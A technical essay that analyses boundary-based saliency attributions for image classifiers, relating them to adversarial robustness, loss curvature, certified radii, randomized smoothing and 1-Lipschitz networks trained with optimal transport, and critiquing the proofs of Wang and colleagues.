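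Wang and colleagues then cite earlier work linking robust predictions to robust attributions, and conclude that saliency maps on robust models should resemble boundary normals. This follows only if BSM points along the normal and robust models have a small λ, and the proposition establishes neither condition.

### One score or the difference of two

Even a λ of 0 doesn't guarantee that the saliency map points along the boundary normal, because BSM uses one class score and the normal depends on two. In the earlier classifier with scores 3x₁ + 10x₂ and 6x₂ + 5, the saliency map and BSM are both (3, 10), about 20° away from the normal.

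The error can be arbitrarily large. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of x to every score changes each score's gradient but not the softmax probabilities, the loss or the gradient of the loss. For example, the scores −3x₁ − 4x₂ − 5 and −6x₁ − 8x₂ have the same margin as the linear example, but the saliency map is (−3, −4), which points directly away from the predicted class. Adding the same rapidly oscillating function to every score would make λ very large without moving the boundary. So a small λ for the class score is neither necessary nor sufficient for the margin's gradient to agree with the normal.

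Someone can exploit this to manipulate heatmaps. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a VGG19 ImageNet network altered without changing its softmax outputs. Heatmaps computed from its pre-softmax scores highlight the upper left corner whatever the image shows, while those computed after the softmax are unchanged. Even without tampering, training doesn't determine the shared part of the scores, because the loss doesn't depend on it. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could produce networks with the same outputs but very different pre-softmax gradients.

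Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a network's class scores implicitly describe how likely each image is within its class, and that the gradients of these scores show recognisable structure when this description is close to the real distribution of images. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with a penalty that brings the two closer, the gradients became more structured and more explanatory, but accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20%. They conjecture that adversarial training has a similar effect, but they didn't test this. If they are right, some of the clarity of a robust model's saliency maps could come from a part of the scores that doesn't affect the boundary.

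Using softmax probabilities removes the shared part. If p_j is the probability of class j, then

∇ log p_c = Σⱼ p_j (∇f_c − ∇f_j),

so the gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the margins over all the rivals. With a single rival it points exactly along the gradient of m. Its length is another matter. In the linear example, the gradient of the probability p_c has length 0.0002 at the input, where the network is almost certain, and 1.25 at the boundary. The gap between the two is about 1.25 even though the direction never changes. The margin avoids both problems.

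### Jumps between linear regions

In a ReLU network, even the margin's gradient can jump at the edge of a linear region. Local robustness can still hold, because its definition compares every point with the fixed input x, and the nearest jump is some distance from x. But λ may have to be very large.

In the two-boundary example, the gradient at (0, 0) is (−0.5, 0) and jumps to (0, −4) at a distance of 0.74, a change of length 4.03. For any δ below 0.74, λ can be 0, but the nearest boundary point is at distance 1, so the proposition needs a larger δ. The smallest λ that works for the larger δ is 4.03/0.74, or about 5.4, and the bound on the gap is also 5.4. The true gap is 4.03, so the inequality holds, but it is useless because it would allow BSM, which has length 4 here, to point in any direction. At (0, 0.74), just short of the jump, λ would have to exceed 400.

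Wang and colleagues argue that saliency maps are often not perpendicular to any real piece of the boundary. As evidence, they note that attacks with many gradient steps usually beat the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step in the direction given by the signs of the gradient at the input.

### A bound on the angle

A version for the margin avoids the problems with length and with shared scores. Suppose the gradient of m is L-Lipschitz between x and x′, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. Write v for ∇m(x′), which is parallel to the normal, and u for ∇m(x). Since the points are ρ apart,

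‖u − v‖ ≤ Lρ.

Drawn from the origin, u therefore ends somewhere in a ball of radius Lρ around the tip of v. If Lρ is less than ‖v‖, the ball doesn't contain the origin, and u makes the largest possible angle with v when it just touches the surface of the ball. At that point u, v and the radius form a right-angled triangle with v as its longest side, so

angle between ∇m(x) and n ≤ arcsin(Lρ / ‖∇m(x′)‖).

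With L = 0.5, ρ = 1 and a gradient of length 2 at the boundary, the ratio is 0.25 and the angle is at most 14.5°. This bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because the margin 2x₁ + 0.484x₁x₂ − 0.0625x₁² + 0.0625x₂² reaches it. This margin has the same L, ρ and boundary gradient length for the input (1, 0), whose nearest boundary point is (0, 0), and its gradient at the input is 14.5° from the normal at that boundary point. Multiplying all the scores by 10 leaves the bound unchanged, because L and the length of the gradient are both multiplied by 10.

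The bound gets weaker as the boundary moves away. If L and the gradient's length stay the same, doubling ρ to 2 raises the limit to 30°, tripling it raises the limit to 49°, and at ρ = 4 there is no limit. Being farther from the boundary should therefore, if anything, make it harder for the gradient to agree with the normal. For a robust model to have better agreement, its gradient has to change more slowly relative to its length, by enough to make up for the longer distance.

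ReLU networks have no finite L, but the triangle argument still works if we replace Lρ with the total length of the gradient's jumps between x and x′. In the two-boundary example, this total is 4.03, which exceeds the gradient's length of 4 at the boundary, so the argument puts no limit on the angle, which is actually 90°.

### Curvature and adversarial training

Adversarial training asks only that decisions stay correct near each training image. A network could in principle manage this with a gradient that swings about wildly, so the steadier gradient needs an explanation. One comes from expanding the loss ℓ around an input. Let g be its gradient and H its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If ν ≥ 0 is the largest eigenvalue of H, which measures the strongest upward curvature, then for perturbations of ℓ2 length at most ε the expanded loss is at most

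ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖ + ½ε²ν.

Adversarial training reduces the worst-case loss within the perturbation limit. It can do this by shrinking the gradient or by reducing the curvature, so we have reason to expect both.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training sharply reduced the curvature in ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They trained the existing networks for a few more epochs on adversarial examples, then estimated the eigenvalues of H at 100 test images. In a ReLU network the Hessian of the scores is zero within each region, so they compared gradients a finite distance apart, which also captures the jumps in the gradient between regions.

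They also prove that curvature shortens the distance to the boundary if the loss is exactly quadratic. If the loss has to rise by c before the decision changes, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation has a length of at least

(‖g‖/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, this lower bound approaches 1 as ν approaches 0, and is 0.5 at ν = 4 and about 0.33 at ν = 12. An upper bound has the same form, with ‖g‖ replaced by the size of g's component in the direction of strongest curvature, and it also decreases as ν increases.

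To find out whether low curvature causes robustness or only accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks without adversarial examples but with a penalty on

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² / h²,

where z is a direction of high curvature and h sets the distance. This is close to penalising λ² for the gradient of the loss. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with attacks of 20 PGD steps limited to 8/255 in ℓ∞.

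| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, attacked | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| Curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Training with the penalty gives 83% to 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. That's good evidence that a steadier gradient contributes to robustness, but the penalty is also lower for shorter gradients, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of direction.

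The curvature of the loss has the same weakness as a measure. With two classes and the usual logarithmic loss,

H = p(1 − p) ∇m ∇mᵀ − (1 − p) ∇²m,

where p is the probability of the correct class and ∇²m is the Hessian of the margin. The first term is there even when the margin is linear. In the linear example, the loss has a curvature of 0.25 × 25 = 6.25 at the boundary, though the gradient of m never changes. Part of the measured fall in curvature may therefore come from shorter gradients.

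Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also report the average cosine between the loss gradient and the direction of strongest curvature, which is more informative about direction. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.43 to 0.90 after the adversarial training. For a linear margin the cosine is exactly 1, because the loss curves only along ∇m. Shorter gradients alone would shrink the first term of H relative to the second, which would probably lower the cosine. The rise therefore suggests that the margin itself became closer to linear.

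The attack results support this. With perturbations limited to 4/255, the original CIFAR-10 network classified 38.0% of images correctly after FGSM but only 0.2% after 20 PGD steps. For the adversarially trained network, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. A single gradient at the input is therefore nearly as good a guide to the boundary as 20 successive gradients in the adversarially trained network, but a poor guide in the original one.

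### Flat boundaries

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also plotted cross-sections of the boundary, which looked flatter after adversarial training. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary's curvature directly in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They used the difference of two class scores, whose gradient is normal to the boundary, and replaced the ReLUs of a ResNet-50 with a smooth alternative so that second derivatives exist. At boundary points near 50 CIFAR-10 test images, they calculated the principal curvatures, which measure how sharply the boundary bends in each direction along its surface.

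Adversarial training flattened the boundary, more so near the images than far from them. In the standard network, the boundary near an image tended to curve away from it. The training method affected the boundary's curvature and its distance from the images much more than the architecture or test accuracy did. Distance measurements on a much larger network, a WideResNet-70, gave consistent results.

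However, the flatness of the boundary doesn't determine whether the gradient at an input is parallel to the nearby normal. Principal curvatures describe how the normal turns along the boundary, whereas the difference between the saliency map and BSM depends on how the gradient changes between the boundary and the input. For the margin m(x) = x₁(2 + x₂), the boundary nearest to (1, 0) is the straight line x₁ = 0, but the gradient at (1, 0) is (2, 1), about 27° from the normal. For the margin 3 − ‖x‖, the boundary is a circle, yet the gradient at (2, 0) is exactly parallel to the normal at the nearest boundary point. The flattening that Paiton and colleagues found is consistent with a margin that has become more linear overall, but it doesn't measure the agreement between gradients and normals.

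### The measured gaps

Wang and colleagues compared the gradients at the two points, using 5,000 correctly classified images from CIFAR-10 and 1,500 from a subset of ImageNet. The table gives the average ℓ2 differences between attributions.

| Data and training | Saliency map and BSM | IG and BIG | IG and AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 59.96 | 31.22 | 28.20 |
| CIFAR-10, robust (ℓ2, 0.5) | 1.23 | 2.73 | 1.43 |
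| ImageNet, standard | 8.48 | 17.07 | 13.52 |
| ImageNet, robust (ℓ2, 3.0) | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, robust (ℓ∞, 4/255) | 2.25 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| ImageNet, robust (ℓ∞, 8/255) | 1.61 | 1.45 | 0.86 |

Only the column for the saliency map and BSM compares gradients at single points. IG differs from BIG even when every gradient is parallel to the normal. In the linear example, BIG and IG from a zero baseline are about 13 apart.

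For the networks trained in ℓ2, the gap between the saliency map and BSM fell by a factor of 49 on CIFAR-10 and 21 on ImageNet, even though the boundary was about nine times as far away in the robust CIFAR-10 network and almost five times as far in the ImageNet one. But a network with smaller gradients has a smaller gap even if its gradient changes direction just as much. The conference slides by Wang and colleagues also give the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors and so ignores their length.

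| Data | Standard | Robust (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet | 0.28 | 0.13 |

These distances correspond to angles of about 56° and 18° on CIFAR-10, and 44° and 30° on ImageNet. The directions agree better in the robust networks, but the improvement is much smaller than the ℓ2 gaps suggest, particularly on ImageNet.

By a rough calculation, most of the fall in the ℓ2 gap comes from shorter gradients. If the gradient has the same length r at the input and at the boundary, and the cosine distance between the two gradients is d, the ℓ2 gap is r√(2d). The change in d then accounts for a factor of 3 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on ImageNet, and shorter gradients account for the remaining factors of about 16 and 14. This calculation treats averages as if they described a single image, so only the orders of magnitude mean much.

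However, the cosines understate how much steadier the gradient has become, because the boundary is farther from the input in the robust networks. On CIFAR-10, the gradient turns by about 56° over a distance of 0.12 in the standard network and 18° over a distance of 1.10 in the robust one. On ImageNet, it turns by 44° over 0.55 in the standard network and 30° over 2.62 in the robust one. Under the angle bound, the gradient must turn less per unit of distance for agreement to improve while the boundary moves away.

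These figures don't measure the angle to the normal, because both gradients are of the class score rather than the margin. If the class score shares a large, steady component with its rival's, the cosine distance can be tiny even when the margin's gradient turns by a large angle. For example, adding 40x₂ to both scores in the two-boundary example gives class-score gradients of (−0.5, 40) and (0, 36) at the two points. Their cosine distance is less than 0.0001, though the margin's gradients are at right angles. Nothing suggests that trained networks are this extreme, but repeating the measurement with the margin would show whether they are. The ImageNet figures are also weaker because the search found no boundary for about a quarter of the images in both the standard and the ℓ2-robust network.

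The two networks trained in ℓ∞ have larger gaps than the one trained in ℓ2, even though their boundaries are closer in ℓ2. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in ℓ∞ makes the gradient more stable in the dual norm, ℓ1, rather than in ℓ2. This is plausible but untested. The slides include no cosines for these two networks, so the gaps may be larger because the gradients change direction more or because they are longer.

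### Does alignment make saliency maps clearer?

Wang and colleagues claim in their paper's title that robust models are more interpretable because their attributions look normal, meaning perpendicular to nearby decision boundaries. To test this, they measured how well attributions locate the object in an image. In the standard ResNet50, images with a smaller gap between the saliency map and BSM tended to have a larger share of the saliency map's positive values inside the box around the object, with a correlation of 0.46. The correlation was 0.40 for a measure of overlap with the box, but −0.19 and 0.07 for two other measures they introduced.

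The paper's own results contain a more direct test, and it goes against the claim. If a robust model's saliency maps were clearer because its gradients agree with the nearest boundary, BSM should bring the same benefit to a standard model, since it takes the gradient at the boundary. The share of positive values inside the box was 0.60 for saliency maps in the ℓ2-robust network and 0.47 in the standard one. In the standard network, BSM also scored 0.47, while BIG scored 0.54. The failed searches may have lowered BSM's score somewhat, but it is more likely that adversarial training changes which features the boundary depends on, as well as how closely the gradient aligns with its normal.

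### More robustness without more agreement

Wang and colleagues also infer that training with a larger ε brings attributions closer to their boundary versions. Their evidence is a single pair of ImageNet networks trained with ℓ∞ limits of 4/255 and 8/255. The gap between the saliency map and BSM was 2.25 at the smaller limit and 1.61 at the larger.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports a case where the trend goes the other way. It compares the gradients at successive steps of a PGD attack. At the first step, their average cosine was 0.758 in a network trained with ε = 0.1 but only 0.198 in one trained with ε = 0.2, where it also varied more between images. The paper concludes that strong robustness does not require consistently aligned gradients. This doesn't contradict the ResNet50 results, because it compares neighbouring points on an attack path rather than the input and the nearest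 boundary. But it suggests that stronger adversarial training does not automatically produce steady gradients. The gradient can change direction considerably within a large ball even when the decision stays the same throughout, and the saliency map is then a poor substitute for BSM, however robust the network is.

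## How do boundary-based attributions relate to certified radii?

A successful attack gives an upper bound on ρ(x), and a certificate gives a lower one: a proof that no perturbation shorter than some radius R changes the decision. If t is the length of the shortest successful perturbation found so far, then

R ≤ ρ(x) ≤ t.

In the two-boundary example, the true distance is 1. DeepFool's perturbation gives a t of about 2, and dividing the margin of 1 by its Lipschitz constant of 4 gives R = 0.25.

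BSM and BIG use the point at the upper end of this bracket, and neither certifies anything on its own. Even with the exact nearest point, BSM can give the same attribution for inputs at very different distances from the boundary, as in the linear example. But a certificate can confirm that BSM takes its gradient at a nearest boundary point, because if R equals t, no boundary point is closer than the one the attack found.

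An exact certificate also gives the direction of the boundary. Moving straight away from the nearest boundary point adds one unit to ρ per unit moved, so the gradient of ρ at x is the unit normal n. Suppose R never exceeds ρ, the two are equal at x, and both have a gradient there. Then ρ − R has its minimum at x, so its gradient there is zero and R has the same gradient as ρ. The gradient of R can therefore serve as an attribution, and it equals n wherever the certificate is exact. Where R is less than ρ, the two gradients can differ.

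### Limits on slope and curvature

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that computing a network's smallest Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices takes less computation, but often gives a constant too large to be useful. The two-boundary margin shows how this overestimate builds up. A network can compute the margin, min(a, b), from two hidden units, a and ReLU(a − b). The hidden layer's matrix has norm 4.03 and the output weights have norm 1.41, so the product is 5.70 and the certified radius is 0.175. This certificate is valid, but its gradient is the saliency map divided by 5.70, which is at a right angle to the normal of the nearest boundary.

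A limit on curvature can do better. Suppose the gradient of m changes by at most K per unit of distance, and let g be the gradient at x. Over a distance r, the margin can fall by at most ‖g‖r + ½Kr². Along the direction −g, it must fall by at least ‖g‖r − ½Kr². Setting each expression equal to m(x) gives both ends of the bracket:

R = (√(‖g‖² + 2Km(x)) − ‖g‖) / K,

t = (‖g‖ − √(‖g‖² − 2Km(x))) / K.

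The formula for t needs ‖g‖² to be at least 2Km(x). With a margin of 1, a gradient of length 2 and K = 1, the bounds on the distance are 0.449 and 0.586, and the linearised distance is 0.5. K also limits the direction of the boundary, because the gradient can change by at most 0.586 between x and x′. By the triangle argument used earlier for the angle bound, the normal at x′ is within 17° of the gradient at x. With K = 0.1, the distance is between 0.494 and 0.506 and the angle is at most 1.5°, so one gradient and one constant certify the distance and, approximately, the attribution.

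*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives closed-form robustness certificates based on curvature, as well as "attack certificates", which are radii at which a perturbation provably succeeds. Together, they narrow the range of radii not proven either safe or unsafe.

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, solve a harder problem that sometimes yields the nearest point itself. For a number η, they minimise

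½‖z − x‖² + η m(z)

over all points z. On the boundary m is zero, so the minimum can't exceed ½ρ², and every η gives a lower bound on the distance. The minimisation is normally intractable because m isn't convex. But the squared distance adds a curvature of 1 in every direction, so if the curvature of m is never below −K, the whole expression is convex for η between 0 and 1/K. Singla and Feizi then choose the η that gives the highest lower bound. If the minimising z lies on the boundary, it is provably the nearest boundary point.

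This happened in 44.17% of cases in a two-layer network trained on MNIST, 22.59% in a three-layer network and 19.53% in a four-layer network. In those cases, BSM could use a boundary point with a proof. The share falls with depth, and Singla and Feizi note that curvature bounds on deep networks can be very large unless training limits them. Their main results also require differentiable activations, which excludes ReLUs.

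### Exact distances in ReLU networks

For a ReLU network, a geometric search through the linear regions around the input can find the exact distance to the decision boundary. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) presents GeoCert, which fits the largest ball around x inside the regions where the decision stays the same. In the two-boundary example, a ball growing from (0, 0) first meets the line where the gradient changes, at distance 0.74. The search adds the region beyond that line and continues until the ball touches the decision boundary at (0, 1), at distance 1. This gives ρ, x′ and the normal together.

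Each step of GeoCert solves a small optimisation problem to find the distance to a region's side. In *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*, Fromherz, Leino and colleagues (2020) replace each side with the infinite plane that contains it, so the distance has a simple formula. Their method is much faster, but it returns no answer when it can't determine whether the nearest part of a plane belongs to an actual decision boundary.

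Neither approach scales to the networks for which researchers usually want heatmaps. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) reports that formal verification's running time usually grows with the square of the number of neurons and layers. Even in the leading verification competitions, the segmentation networks (which classify every pixel) all have fewer than a million parameters.

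### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network by certifying a different classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, let the original network classify each noisy copy, and return the class with the most votes. If the winning class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the smoothed classifier's decision can't change within an ℓ2 radius of

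R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With two classes this is σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

For two classes, Cohen and colleagues prove the radius by finding the worst case. Among all classifiers that give class A the probability p_A at x, one with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ gives it the lowest probability at x + δ. That probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). No one could certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

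The formula is exact for a flat boundary, because that is the worst case. In the linear example with σ = 1, noise leaves the decision unchanged with probability Φ(2) = 0.977, and R = 2. With σ = 4, the probability falls to 0.69, but R is still 2. R equals ρ at every point near (5, 0), so its gradient there is the unit normal, (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying all the scores by 10 or adding the same function to each of them changes BSM but not R or its gradient, because R depends only on decisions.

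In the two-boundary example, the noise has to stay below 2 in the first coordinate and below 1 in the second. With σ = 1, the probability of this is

Φ(2) × Φ(1) = 0.977 × 0.841 = 0.822,

so R = Φ⁻¹(0.822) = 0.924. The gradient of R is about (−0.17, −0.91). It points 11° away from the normal of the nearest boundary, while the saliency map at the same input is 90° away. Smoothing has turned the gradient towards the boundary that matters most.

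SmoothGrad also rotates the gradient. It averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, which is equivalent to taking the gradient of the average score, so it produces the saliency map of a model that averages its scores over those copies. Cohen and colleagues instead count the copies' votes for each class, and the two kinds of smoothing can favour different classes. At (0, 0.5) with σ = 1, the original class gets 68% of the votes, but the average margin is −0.16, which favours the rival. The table compares the two gradients at (0, 0), with angles measured from the normal of the nearest boundary.

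| σ | R | Gradient of R | Angle | SmoothGrad on m | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | (0.00, −1.00) | 0° | (−0.50, 0.00) | 90° |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | (0.00, −1.00) | 0° | (−0.47, −0.27) | 60° |
| 1 | 0.92 | (−0.17, −0.91) | 11° | (−0.39, −0.91) | 23° |
| 2 | 0.41 | (−0.43, −0.76) | 29° | (−0.32, −1.42) | 13° |

The gradient of R is most accurate when there is little noise, because the few noisy copies that change the decision then almost all cross the nearest boundary. SmoothGrad, as before, needs more noise.

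In practice, however, sampling cannot produce the values in the top row. With σ = 0.2, only about 3 noisy copies in 10 million change the decision, so a realistic sample would contain none and give no information about direction. Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. If all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same class, p_A is at least 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of 3.8σ. For σ = 0.2 that is 0.76, although the exact probability would give 1.00.

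### Which classifier the radius belongs to

R certifies the smoothed classifier, and it can be larger or smaller than the original network's ρ. In the two-boundary example, the smoothed classifier's nearest boundary is about 0.97 away, slightly closer than the original's. R can also be much larger than ρ. If the linear classifier is changed to predict the rival class inside a disc of radius 0.01 around (5.1, 0), its boundary distance at (5, 0) drops from 2 to 0.09. With σ = 1, however, only about 1 noisy copy in 20,000 lands in the disc, so R is still 1.999. This R does not guarantee that the original network is safe within 1.999.

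With two classes, the shape of the regions determines whether R overstates or understates the original ρ. If the predicted class's region is convex, as in the two-boundary example, it lies entirely on one side of the flat surface that touches it at x′, and R can't exceed ρ. If the rival's region is convex, R can't be less than ρ. Paiton and colleagues found that boundaries in a standard network tend to curve away from images, which is closer to the case where R overstates the original network's robustness.

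The same caution applies to attributions. The gradient of R explains the smoothed classifier's certificate, and in the disc example it is almost unaffected by the original network's nearest boundary. BSM on the original network would show that boundary if the search found it. The gradient of R is probably the better choice for someone who deploys the smoothed classifier, and BSM for someone who deploys the original.

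Larger certified radii require more noise, which lowers accuracy. On ImageNet in 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correct within a radius of 0.5, using a smoothed classifier with a standard accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3.0, the certified share was 12%, and the best classifier for that radius had a standard accuracy of 44%.

### Theorem 1 and the radius in its proof

Wang and colleagues argue that smoothing makes gradients resemble boundary normals. Theorem 1 in their 2021 preprint states that, for a network with one layer of ReLUs, the smoothed network's saliency maps at x and at the closest adversarial example x′ differ by at most roughly λ, where λ shrinks in proportion to 1/σ.

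The proof replaces the noisy ReLU with a softplus of sharpness β, which is a rounded ReLU. An existing theorem limits how fast a softplus network's gradient can change, so the difference between the two saliency maps is at most a constant times β‖x − x′‖. Wang and colleagues then substitute the certified radius R for ‖x − x′‖ and express β and R in terms of σ.

Replacing the distance with R is invalid in general. Wang and colleagues write that the boundary is "at least" R away, so R may be smaller than the distance. Using a smaller number on the right-hand side makes the limit too strict, and the true difference between the saliency maps could exceed it. In the two-boundary example, R is 0.924 and the smoothed classifier's boundary distance is 0.97, so R is about 5% too small. The step is valid when the boundary is flat and the class probabilities are exact, because R then equals the distance.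 Otherwise the proof needs an upper bound on the distance, such as the length of a successful attack on the smoothed classifier.

The preprint also wrongly makes β proportional to 1/σ². It should be proportional to 1/σ, because the noise that turns a ReLU into a softplus has a standard deviation of about 1.8/β. With this correction, the σ in R cancels the σ in β, and the factor 1/σ disappears from the formula for λ.

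Keeping the real distance fixes both problems. For a single unit with weights w, Gaussian noise turns the gradient into Φ(w·x/(σ‖w‖)) × w, and because Φ never rises faster than 1/√(2π),

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖x − x′‖ / (√(2π) σ).

So the conclusion of Theorem 1 survives for one layer, with the distance where the preprint has R.

Wang and colleagues replaced the theorem in the version published in 2022. The new proof uses the exact formula for a noisy ReLU and doesn't mention the certified radius. It claims only that λ decreases as σ grows, and the argument is sound. But it limits the two gradients separately instead of limiting their difference, so λ depends on the length of the whole image:

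λ = ‖w‖ × erf((‖x‖ + ‖x − x′‖) / (√2 σ)).

The error function, erf, is practically 1 for any argument above 3. A 224 by 224 colour image with pixel values around 0.5 has a length of about 194, so at σ = 0.35 the published bound is practically ‖w‖. This bound is correct but gives no information at this noise level, because both gradients lie between zero and w and their difference can never exceed ‖w‖. Using the real distance instead gives a bound of 0.57‖w‖ for points 0.5 apart.

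Neither version shows that the gradient turns towards the normal. In a one-layer network, the saliency map of a class is always a multiple of that class's weight vector, with or without noise, so smoothing changes only its length. The turn in the two-boundary example requires a network whose gradient points in different directions at different inputs.

### The test on ResNet50

To check the theorem on a deep network, Wang and colleagues computed SmoothGrad for a ResNet50 at the input and at the boundary point, using five noise levels from 0.15 to 0.35. They report that the two attributions are more similar in a smoothed model.

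A more general argument predicts this for any network. The two SmoothGrad maps average the same gradient function over two clouds of noisy images, centred on x and x′. The clouds overlap more as σ grows, so the averages must move closer together. For a score with Lipschitz constant L, the maps differ by at most about 0.8L‖x − x′‖/σ, whatever the network's depth. The average distance to the boundary in the standard ImageNet network is 0.548, and two clouds this far apart share 7% of their probability at σ = 0.15 and 43% at σ = 0.35. The same limit applies to any two points this far apart, even if neither is near a boundary. The test therefore supports the claim that smoothed gradients are steady, but it is weak evidence that they have aligned with a boundary. Shorter gradients could also explain part of the fall in the difference between the maps, as with the earlier ℓ2 gaps.

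The same paper's localisation results fit the view of SmoothGrad as the saliency map of another model. The share of positive attribution inside the box around the object was 0.55 for SmoothGrad and 0.54 for BIG on the standard ResNet50, and 0.62 for SmoothGrad and 0.74 for BIG on the ℓ2-robust network. Wang and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad does well on the standard network because it explains a smoothed, more robust version of it, and that this advantage nearly disappears when the network is already robust. If so, SmoothGrad's good score on the standard network is weak evidence about that network's own boundary.

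### Networks whose output is a distance

Another approach is to design the network so that its output gives the certificate. Let f be a score whose sign decides between two classes, and suppose f is 1-Lipschitz. By the earlier Lipschitz bound, |f(x)| is then a certified ℓ2 radius, which can be computed with a single run of the network.

Béthune and colleagues argue that this constraint doesn't restrict the boundary, because dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant doesn't change its decisions. To show that constrained networks can fit complicated boundaries, they trained one to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels.

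Rescaling alone doesn't make the certificate useful. Dividing the two-boundary margin by 4 gives a 1-Lipschitz function, but its value at (0, 0) is 0.25 and its gradient still points along the wrong axis. The ideal function is the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. Its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. Béthune and colleagues prove that its certificate is exact and that the step −f(x)∇f(x) leads to the boundary.

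For the two-boundary example, the signed distance function inside the predicted class's region is min{2 − x₁, 1 − x₂}. At (0, 0) its value is 1 and its gradient is (0, −1), so one evaluation gives the radius, the normal and the nearest point, (0, 1). For a signed distance function, the saliency map and BSM are identical, and BIG divides the boundary distance among the features. The gradient is n along the whole path from x′ to x, so feature i receives ρnᵢ², and the attributions add up to the distance. In the linear example, where the distance is 2, BIG on the signed distance function is (0.72, 1.28).

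The ideal boundary is unknown for real images, so training can only approximate this function. Béthune and colleagues use weight matrices that preserve lengths and an activation called GroupSort2, which sorts units in pairs and, unlike a ReLU, doesn't set any part of the gradient to zero. The loss function controls a trade-off between large certified radii and a close fit to the training data. Maximising the average certified radius can leave accuracy close to chance, even when the classes don't overlap, while fitting the training data closely gives small radii. With suitable settings, a small network of this kind reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

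### Training with optimal transport

In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) train f with a loss from optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another at the lowest average distance. Here, the transport pairs each image of one class with an image of the other. At the ideal solution, f changes by exactly 1 per unit of distance along the line between paired images, so on that line it reaches zero at a distance of |f(x)| from x. Because f is 1-Lipschitz, it can't reach zero any closer to x, so x − f(x)∇f(x) is the nearest boundary point. They prove this for two classes separated by a gap, provided the margin set in the loss is small enough.

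The gradient also points from the image towards its partner in the other class. Following it past the boundary should make the image look like the other class, whereas a standard network's adversarial perturbation rarely does so. Serrurier and colleagues show this for handwritten digits and faces, where following the gradient opens a mouth or lightens hair. They find the ImageNet examples less clear, perhaps because it is hard to define a transport plan between every pair of 1,000 classes.

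They compared saliency maps from these networks with maps from ordinary networks of similar architecture. Fidelity is the correlation between the importance of a set of pixels and the drop in the score when noise or zeros replace them. Instability is 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps of nearby images, so a lower value is better. Each cell gives the value for the transport-trained network, then the value for the ordinary one.

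| Data | Fidelity (noise) | Fidelity (zeros) | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.156 / −0.001 | 0.246 / 0.034 | 0.59 / 0.91 |
| CelebA faces, "moustache" | 0.244 / 0.052 | 0.325 / 0.082 | 0.51 / 0.77 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.091 / 0.080 | 0.121 / 0.079 | 0.58 / 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 / 0.004 | 0.147 / 0.049 | 0.60 / 0.74 |

The transport-trained network is better in every cell, though the gain in fidelity to noise is tiny for cats and dogs. Its plain saliency maps also had higher fidelity than any of the five attribution methods that Serrurier and colleagues tried on the ordinary networks. The ImageNet maps agreed better with the image regions that people consider important than the maps from more than 100 other networks, including a ResNet50 trained specifically for such agreement.

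The claim that these saliency maps are equivalent to SmoothGrad holds on fewer datasets. On Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, the two kinds of map are much closer in transport-trained networks than in ordinary ones, but on ImageNet and on cats and dogs, the distance between them is nearly the same in both kinds of network. In the transport-trained ImageNet network, fidelity to noise is 0.001 for SmoothGrad and 0.240 for the saliency map. If f were close to a signed distance function with fairly flat boundaries, averaging over a little noise should hardly change the map. The ImageNet network may be far from that ideal, or the noise may have been too strong.

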